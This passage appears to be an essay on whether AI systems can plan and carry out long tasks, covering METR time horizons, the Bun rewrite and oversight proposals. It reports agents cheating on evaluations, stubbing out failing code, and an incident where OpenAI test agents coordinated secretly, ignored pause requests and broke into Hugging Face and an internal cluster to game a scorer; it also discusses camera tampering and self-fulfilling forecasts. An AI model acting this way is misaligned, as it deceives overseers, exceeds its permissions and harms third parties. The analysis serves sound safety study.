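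In 2022 researchers at Meta announced Cicero, a program that played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an online league. Its average score was more than twice that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It based these predictions on a model of how people usually play, then adjusted them towards moves that would benefit the player making them. It then chose its own moves, wrote messages to support them and updated its plan as replies came in.

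Cicero shows that a machine can plan successfully among people who negotiate, compete and change their minds. But it was playing Diplomacy, which has a fixed map and a complete list of legal moves, and it had records of many earlier games to learn from. Each game was short, and its opponents were trying to win, not to stop a machine from carrying out a plan. A firm with a ten-year plan would face rivals who could invent new products, lobby for new laws or use AI planners of their own.

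## Can AI systems carry long plans out?

A system that has found a good plan can still make a mistake while carrying it out. Tallinn expected that adding execution to a good predictor would be trivial, and Karnofsky was less sure. AI companies have now produced some evidence by turning language models into agents. An agent is a model with access to software tools. It takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next.

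### How small errors add up

Suppose a system carries out each step of a plan correctly with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. To find how long a plan it can complete with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

```
n = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

| Success per step | Steps at a 50% chance | Steps at an 80% chance | Steps at a 99% chance |
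|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one word at a time, basing each on the words before it. LeCun argued that if every word carries a small risk of error, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

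Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising a system's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete plans ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. If its error rate halves every seven months, the length of plan it can complete doubles every seven months. Its single-step score goes from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% over the same period, so progress appears to be slowing.

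The formula also leaves out the system's ability to correct its mistakes. If a system gets 99% of steps right and notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a mistake unrepaired. The system then has about an even chance of completing 693 steps, instead of 69. This works only for mistakes that it can undo.

Another way to catch mistakes is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. If the mistakes were independent, at least two of the three attempts would be wrong in only about three steps in 10,000, which would extend the plan from 69 steps to about 2,300. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on a long task, it helped only slightly, probably because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

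### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed their task to test execution separately from planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the sequence of words was the plan.

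The first tests covered small and medium-sized models that answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have had about an even chance of completing 69, so the models must have become less accurate as the task went on.

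The models might have become less accurate because the record grew longer, or because their earlier mistakes led them to make more. To find out, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong. When every answer in the record was correct, the models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

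Larger models did better with long records, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record had no mistakes. But they too did worse when the record was full of mistakes. This makes sense for a system that learned to predict what comes next in a text, because a series of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

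Earlier mistakes had little effect on reasoning models' later accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why. Their training had also rewarded correct answers, not only continuing text. Asking a model without this training to check its answers did not completely remove the effect of earlier mistakes, but deleting the earlier turns from its record helped.

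The researchers then tested how many words several leading models of 2025 could add up at once and still be correct at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't get past six words. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

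These results suggest that some failures on long puzzles are mistakes in carrying out a plan. Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models failed once a puzzle became long enough, and concluded that the models gave only an "illusion of thinking". Sinha and colleagues reply that those models had a correct plan and followed it for many steps before they made a mistake.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than running a warehouse. Each step is equally easy, the agent never has to choose between actions, and the numbers can be added in any order, so the task isn't really one long chain. An agent with tools could also write a short program to do it. But earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely in three more realistic tests, including one where agents shop on a website.

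### Measuring tasks in human time

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

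```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *How to game the METR plot* explains that the data determine both h and b.

A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The professionals come to each task without any background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

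*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later in 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. According to METR (2026), they are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models misread what is on it. An agent with a five-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes for screen-based work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes, according to the same source. Newer models have surely improved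 on these figures, but a plan that mixes several kinds of work can fail at whichever kind the agent does worst.

Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a program that can grade the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program tested it.

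### Do long tasks fail because they are long?

METR's figures provide a way to test the simple formula. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the formula would apply with minutes in place of steps. The agent's 50% horizon would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) = 3.1 times its 80% horizon, regardless of the agent's skill.

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. That is a ratio of almost 11. The table compares a constant risk of failure with a curve of METR's form through those two points:

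| Length of task for a person | Chance of success with a constant risk | Chance of success on the measured curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% | 94% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 14 hours 27 minutes | 13% | 35% |

The agent fails at more short tasks and succeeds at more long ones than it would if its risk of failure were constant throughout a task, so something other than length must explain many of its failures.

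Results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest that failure depends largely on the particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure were constant, each of these tasks would have been close to a coin toss, and fewer than one in ten would have given the same result in all six runs, compared with the two-thirds or so that did.

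So an agent's success depends heavily on the task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce a large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant risk of failure per minute within each half. Over all tasks together, its 50% horizon is about 2 hours 10 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 22 minutes. The first is about 6 times the second, compared with 3.1 times within each half.

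The pattern could also arise partly because agents often recover from their mistakes, which should make their chance of success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's figures can't separate this effect from the effect of differences between tasks. Further evidence suggests that length alone doesn't determine success. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

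An agent that fails because every hour brings new risks can only become more careful. If it fails because the plan contains one kind of step that it can't do, it may be able to find a plan without that step or ask a person to do it. But trying again won't help with a task that it fails every time.

An agent's 50% horizon isn't enough to determine how reliable it is. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant risk of failure would imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the measured curve would imply about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Reliability would matter a great deal to a freight firm, which would have little use for an agent that fails one delivery in five.

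### Why the latest horizons are unreliable

By 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best agents accurately. In January METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an agent completes nearly all the tasks, we can't tell from the data how much more it could do.

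The results also depend increasingly on how METR analyses them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, raised a different problem. It often cheated, for instance by getting hold of hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate of Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

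| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The last figure is almost seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval extends to more than five working years.

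METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. Agents can clearly do longer tasks than they used to, but nobody has a precise figure for how long.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

A large software project in May 2026 gives a better idea of what agents can do over many days. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, wanted to translate it from Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents certain kinds of memory error. Copies of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

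Up to 64 copies worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others checked it for mistakes, and another corrected them. At its fastest, the group wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the first draft worked. After the copies sorted out how the parts of the program depended on each other, the compiler (which turns code into something a computer can run) reported about 16,000 errors. The copies fixed these, got Bun's basic commands working, and then worked through its tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May the new version passed the whole test suite on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports.

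The translation added more than a million lines of code. If Claude had a 99.99% chance of getting each line right and nothing had caught its mistakes, the code would have contained about 100 errors. The project succeeded because the compiler, the tests and the copies that reviewed the code kept finding errors, and the agents kept fixing them.

The work on Bun was also less of a single long task than it seems. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. Much of the Bun work could be split up in the same way, since agents could translate most of each of its 1,448 Zig files without waiting for the others. The parts that did depend on each other caused some of the hardest errors.

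Sumner was closely involved throughout. He chose to translate everything at once and keep the original structure. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before the main run. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the work and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the main run, the agents began to interfere with each other's unsaved work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.

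The project falls short of the middle-strength claim because a person helped so much, but it does show that agents can carry out a very large amount of work when a person supplies the overall plan and corrects the process. Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and its tests made about a million separate checks, whereas our freight firm has no such tests for next month's deliveries.

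Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells Claude, so he is not neutral. He says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence of this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI carried out a long series of actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a particular security flaw and had to retrieve a secret code using only that flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever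 solved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place to leave messages for other agents. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers and some private data.

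The agents were trying to pass their test. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without using the intended flaws, but they had read a published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they got each code. So they looked for ways to fool the program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the program worked.

Much of this looks like planning. The agents set intermediate goals, divided the work and changed their approach when they learned something new. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of another that had less left, then sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced to that agent. Another agent roughly compared actions by their predicted outcomes. It considered a risky experiment but dropped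 the idea after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own attempt.

It made a big difference that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Every step in a chain has to succeed, but when many agents look for an opening and share what they find, only one agent has to succeed. If each agent had an independent chance of one in 10,000, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would succeed. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest, which let the group learn things that a single agent probably could not have.

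However, the agents' world model was wrong about the most important fact. OpenAI's scoring program only checked whether the code was correct. An agent could have got full marks by submitting the code it already had, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents also made confident but false predictions about when their computers would restart. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal.

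Unlike the systems that failed to recognise impossible goals in earlier planning tests, many of the agents in this incident concluded that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. They then looked for another way to get a passing score, which is closer to what people fear from a capable planner than a confident but useless plan.

The attack grew out of a series of discoveries, each of which led to the next step. It doesn't show that an agent worked out a plan in advance and then carried it out. Agents had built a similar message board in earlier training runs, and OpenAI unknowingly erased it while repairing the system in early July. New agents built another one within about a day of the tests restarting. Because they had the same training and the same kind of problem, they found much the same solution without needing a plan from the first board.

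It is unclear how well the agents worked together. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol made mistakes, and it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, so nobody knows what they would have achieved with more time.

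The incident is stronger evidence that AI agents can act without permission than that they can act against determined opposition. For most of the attack, the people who could have stopped the agents didn't know what was happening. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some reported on the message board that their access no longer worked, and at least one waited for it to come back. But others turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research computing cluster before a security alert exposed them on 19 July.

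## Is a system that only proposes plans different from one that acts?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run programs and send data to other computers. A system that could only print its plan on a screen could not have carried out the attack by itself. This limit is the appeal of what Karnofsky called a tool.

Karnofsky thought scoring possible actions is probably a separate step from carrying out the best one. If so, a programmer can leave out the second step, and a person can reject the reported plan or change the request. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect deception, because a program can calculate and display scores without being instructed to maximise anything. The program might misunderstand a question and rank a bad plan first, but tricking the user would not help it achieve any goal.

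A planner may need more data, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky suggested keeping the data fixed, perhaps allowing a few safe actions such as web searches, and having the program report what other data would be useful. People could relax their checks on these requests as they gained experience.

In the emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He expected the danger to come from a greedy or malicious user, not from the program.

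### Choosing a report for its effects

Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that reporting is also an action, because a program that can't show everything needs a rule for choosing what to show.

A system that chooses whichever report leads to the best outcome will report something false whenever a false report works better. If the rule is instead to make the reader's beliefs accurate, the system can satisfy it by making its own statements come true. Yudkowsky gives an example borrowed from a forum reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

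The example requires a system that compares possible reports by their effects on the patient. Karnofsky's loop compares treatments and passes the best one to a fixed display routine, so it would never evaluate a discouraging report as a way to end the disease.

Whether a system is steering its user depends on how it selects its output. Suppose a dispatcher distrusts the freight system and always takes the second route on its list. If the system ranks routes by speed, it will still list the fastest one first, and the truck will take a slower one. A system that selects its output to get the truck to London quickly will instead list the fastest route second, so that the dispatcher picks it.

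Today's chatbots don't fit neatly into either category. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that AI companies train them partly by rewarding replies that human evaluators prefer. This selects replies for their effect on the reader, and chatbots often flatter their users or agree with them too readily. Karnofsky expected a tool to be indifferent to its user's reaction, but a chatbot trained this way may not be, even if it can only produce text.

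### Would people leave the last step out?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people will build agents anyway, because agents will be worth more and learn better.

The economic argument for letting a system act without approval is mostly about speed. Suppose a system takes one minute to plan a delivery and a person takes nine minutes to approve it. Making the system ten times faster cuts the total only from 10 minutes to 9.1, while also removing the person cuts it to six seconds. As the system gets faster, approval accounts for a larger share of the delay. In the Bun project, the agents added more than a million lines of code in 11 days. A person reading ten lines a minute would have needed about 42 working weeks to read them.

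A person can also make the results worse. Gwern notes that in chess games between teams of people and programs, some losses eventually came from people clicking on the wrong square. But he accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move to systems that act by themselves.

Tallinn had made a similar point in 2011, that competing groups would want their systems to spend as little time as possible waiting for people. Karnofsky thought people would connect a planner to the world only once they were very confident that it was safe. He later added that anyone reckless enough to connect one sooner to win a race would probably also ignore research on making agents safe.

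Gwern's other argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to try. Suppose a freight firm wants to know the heaviest load, up to 1,000 kg, that a van can carry up a certain hill. A system would need records of about 2,000 trips with random loads to narrow the answer to within a kilogram. If it can choose each load, it can start at 500 kg and halve the range every time, which takes ten trips. In a real example, AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

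However, a person could drive the van up the hill ten times at the system's request, and AlphaGo practised entirely inside a game. Gwern also counts choices within a computation as actions, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and these change nothing outside the computer. The argument is therefore a good reason to let a system choose its experiments, but a much weaker reason to give it a bank account. The argument for letting a system act is more persuasive when the system can learn only by doing the job, as in negotiating with hauliers.

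### Is the danger in the plan itself?

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that the danger comes from the search for a plan, regardless of who carries it out. He imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of acquiring them would also conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and easy to violate. Someone who asks for 100 plans therefore shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable.

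A reader replied that the same argument would apply word for word to beating a grandmaster at chess. Chess programs find winning plans without seeking power, so the argument must begin to apply somewhere between winning at chess and taking over the galaxy. The reader asked why curing cancer should be on the dangerous side. Others suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the real world, but nobody offered a way to measure where the danger begins.

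The actions available to the planner matter too. A planner that can only combine driving, loading and unloading cannot produce a plan to bribe a regulator, however well it searches. Wentworth's argument applies to planners that can propose anything.

Real planners also aren't equally likely to propose every plan that would work. A language model tends to propose plans like those people have written, and most written plans for moving freight don't involve seizing power. This is less reassuring for a goal that no human plan has achieved, because the system may have to propose something unlike any plan in its training data. The user's right to refuse then helps only if the user can recognise a bad plan.

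### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a system that makes predictions instead of plans can affect what happens. Gwern's example is Waze, a navigation app whose route advice changes the traffic because so many drivers follow it.

Suppose a system publishes the risk that a bank will fail. If the published figure is below one half, customers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money and it fails with probability 0.9. The table gives the expected Brier score for several forecasts, where lower is better:

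| Published risk | Actual risk after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts are both accurate and get the same score, so a system that optimizes only for accuracy has no basis for choosing the one that saves the bank.

A system that only publishes forecasts can have a reason to prefer one that causes harm. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail, and lower scores are better. If it publishes an accurate 10% chance of failure, its expected score is 0.09. If it publishes 99% and the resulting panic makes failure 99% likely, its expected score is about 0.01. A system that chose forecasts to get the best score would publish 99%, which would very likely ruin the bank, because near-certain events are easier to predict.

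In other cases, no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road when an app puts the risk of a jam below 50%, which raises the actual risk to 90%, and avoid the road otherwise, which lowers the risk to 10%.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy that he called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. A device randomly hides some of the oracle's forecasts, say one in 100, from everyone until the outcome is known. The oracle earns a score only for the hidden forecasts. Nobody reads those before the outcome, so they can't affect it, and the oracle scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

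The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody has read it. Suppose the bank would have a 20% risk of failing if nobody published a forecast. The oracle publishes 20%, customers stay calm and the actual risk is 10%. But if rumours have already raised the risk without a forecast to 60%, the oracle publishes 60%, which pushes the actual risk to 90%. An honest forecast can therefore start a panic even though the oracle has no incentive to start one.

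The oracle also learns slowly. If one forecast in 100 is hidden and scored, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores, and its users lose an answer for each score. The scores also never measure what happens when people follow the advice, which is the information that matters most for planning.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a world model that forms theories, combined with a program that uses those theories to answer questions and report its uncertainty.

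The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues concentrates on the part that makes predictions, the Predictor. Its training data would distinguish facts from claims. If a haulier's brochure promises that every delivery arrives on time, the data would record that the haulier said so, not that it is true. The Predictor would then have to explain why people say things instead of learning to say them itself. Given a question y and some background x, it would estimate

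```
Pr( y is true | x, training data )
```

The Predictor's training would use only a fixed set of data and some initial assumptions, and would never reward a prediction for what happened after someone used it. In the bank example, the Predictor would therefore get no reward for causing a predictable failure.

A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. For example, if the probability is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. This could stop the 60% bank forecast if someone had listed a bank failure as a harm and the Predictor had predicted the panic.

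Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Their main idea is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a disaster required the Predictor to underestimate the danger in 20 separate answers, and each error had an independent one in ten chance, all 20 would happen together once in 10²⁰ cases. The errors would be far more likely to coincide if something in training pushed them in the same direction, but the proof assumes that any such push is too weak to matter. The proof also doesn't establish whether the training data contain enough information to recognise the danger, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

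A short program around the Predictor would be enough to turn it into an agent:

```
repeat:
    list some possible actions
    for each action, ask for Pr(P | do(action)) and Pr(harm | do(action))
    discard actions whose chance of harm is too high
    execute the remaining action with the highest Pr(P | do(action))
```

Without the check for harm, this is close to Tallinn's "master function". Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build agents this way. They want any goal-seeking to happen in an outer program that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking each action for harm.

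That would be easier to audit than goals hidden in a neural network, but the agent would be only as safe as its definition of harm and its limit on risk. Small risks also add up over thousands of actions, just as small errors do in a long plan.

The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished method. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The announcement also describes agents built on the Predictor as a direction of current research. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

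### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded job, rather than the single mind with goals that people often picture. A freight firm might use one service to forecast demand, another to plan routes and a third to book trucks. Each would have a fixed budget and deadline, and people would decide what to do with the results. Drexler expected specialised services to be able to do everything a general agent could, including developing better AI.

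This has practical advantages. The route planner doesn't need a model of the firm's owner, so it has no basis for planning around an attempt to switch it off. The firm can also ask two services the same question and compare their answers. But a person or a program has to connect the services. A program that decides which service to call next and acts on the results is itself an agent. Gwern's argument about speed applies too, because people who pass results from one service to another slow the process down.

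Giving a system a narrow task may also fail to limit its behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident each had a narrow task, yet hundreds of them joined the attack. Unlike the services Drexler had in mind, they were general-purpose agents with broad skills and large computing budgets. The incident suggests that a bounded service needs limits on what it can do as well as a narrow task.

The Bun project, which divided the work among translators, checkers and fixers, came closer to what Drexler describes. But they were all copies of one general model, and a single program coordinated them.

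### The 2012 forecasts

Karnofsky said in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture" of how AI with general abilities would work. A year earlier, Tallinn had estimated a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first such AI would be a tool that had no harmful side effects and that nobody used to create another kind of AI.

Chat systems came before agents, and when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 it answered questions without taking actions of its own. In 2023, a contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this. But the same contributor thought Gwern was proving right, because developers were turning chat systems into agents as fast as they could. The agents of 2025 and 2026 have strengthened the case for that judgement.

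Karnofsky was right that planning and acting can be separate. The same language model can run as a chatbot or, in a loop with software tools, as an agent, and a developer can leave the tools out. But he was too optimistic about how long people would wait before adding them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 before it knew how to keep them inside their test. It did try to isolate them, so it wasn't reckless in the way Karnofsky had in mind, but it had far less confidence than he expected people to require.

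Gwern's economic argument has held up better than the argument about learning. Language models acquired broad abilities mainly by predicting text people had already written, without choosing their own experiments. Training by trial and error became important later, when companies wanted models that could reason at length and use tools.

Karnofsky had changed his mind by 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that learning by trial and error might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also thought it would be extremely hard to see how such systems reached their answers, though he still saw some potential in tools. Useful chatbots arrived before useful agents, but their reasoning is much less transparent than he had hoped in 2012.

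## Why is it hard to state the goal?

Somebody has to tell a system what counts as success, whether it reports its plan or carries it out. That was easy in the truck example because "package in London" was a fact that a state could contain, so the program only had to check for it. In open-ended work, the goal proposition P can be wrong or incomplete, and then even perfect prediction and search will produce the wrong plan.

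### When the world model changes

A system can only test whether P is true inside its own world model. A classical planner's model is made of facts that a person chose, but a learned model such as MuZero's represents situations as lists of numbers that nobody has labelled. If a freight system learned its model this way, its programmers would have to work out which lists mean that the package is in London.

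The definition can also stop working later, if the system changes its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a system that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The system then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can no longer use the old definition to determine which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

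He also gives an example small enough to calculate. A system believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a translation from the new positions to the old ones that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as well as possible. The best translation from ten runs of his program was roughly this:

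| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end matches the old one, so the system should stand at position 5, as most people would expect. But if the goal had been to stand at position 2, the new position 2 would get a utility of 1 and position 3 a utility of about 0.5, although nobody had decided that position 3 should count for half.

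De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and it needs too much computation for large ones.

A programmer can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the system perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its world model changes. AIXI's reward works like this. De Blanc thought this approach unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the system might learn to manipulate.

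### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore that possibility with a system that guards a diamond by controlling the machinery of a vault. Its world model takes the video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge only whether the predicted videos look good, because many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system executes the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

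Suppose the system has found two plans:

| Plan | Chance that the diamond is safe | Chance that the video shows the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the thief | 95% | 95% |
| Let the thief in and put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera | 0% | 99% |

The system chooses the photograph, and it accurately predicts how the video will look. The fault is that the system is maximising the chance of some evidence for P, "the diamond is safe", when people wanted P itself.

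Extra cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a good enough planner might fool them all. The owner would also have to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from his own security system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests asking the world model instead. The model must in some sense know that there is a photograph in front of the camera, since otherwise it couldn't predict the video. So the paper considers training a "reporter", an addition to the world model that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

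People can check the reporter's answers only in cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right: one that translates the information in the world model into human terms, and one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, so training on cases people understand doesn't favor either one. If the people who supply the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the second reporter will score better, because it copies the mistakes.

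In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training method its researchers had thought of, they could describe a system that would still give false answers. They did not claim that such systems would necessarily arise in practice.

### What the goal leaves out

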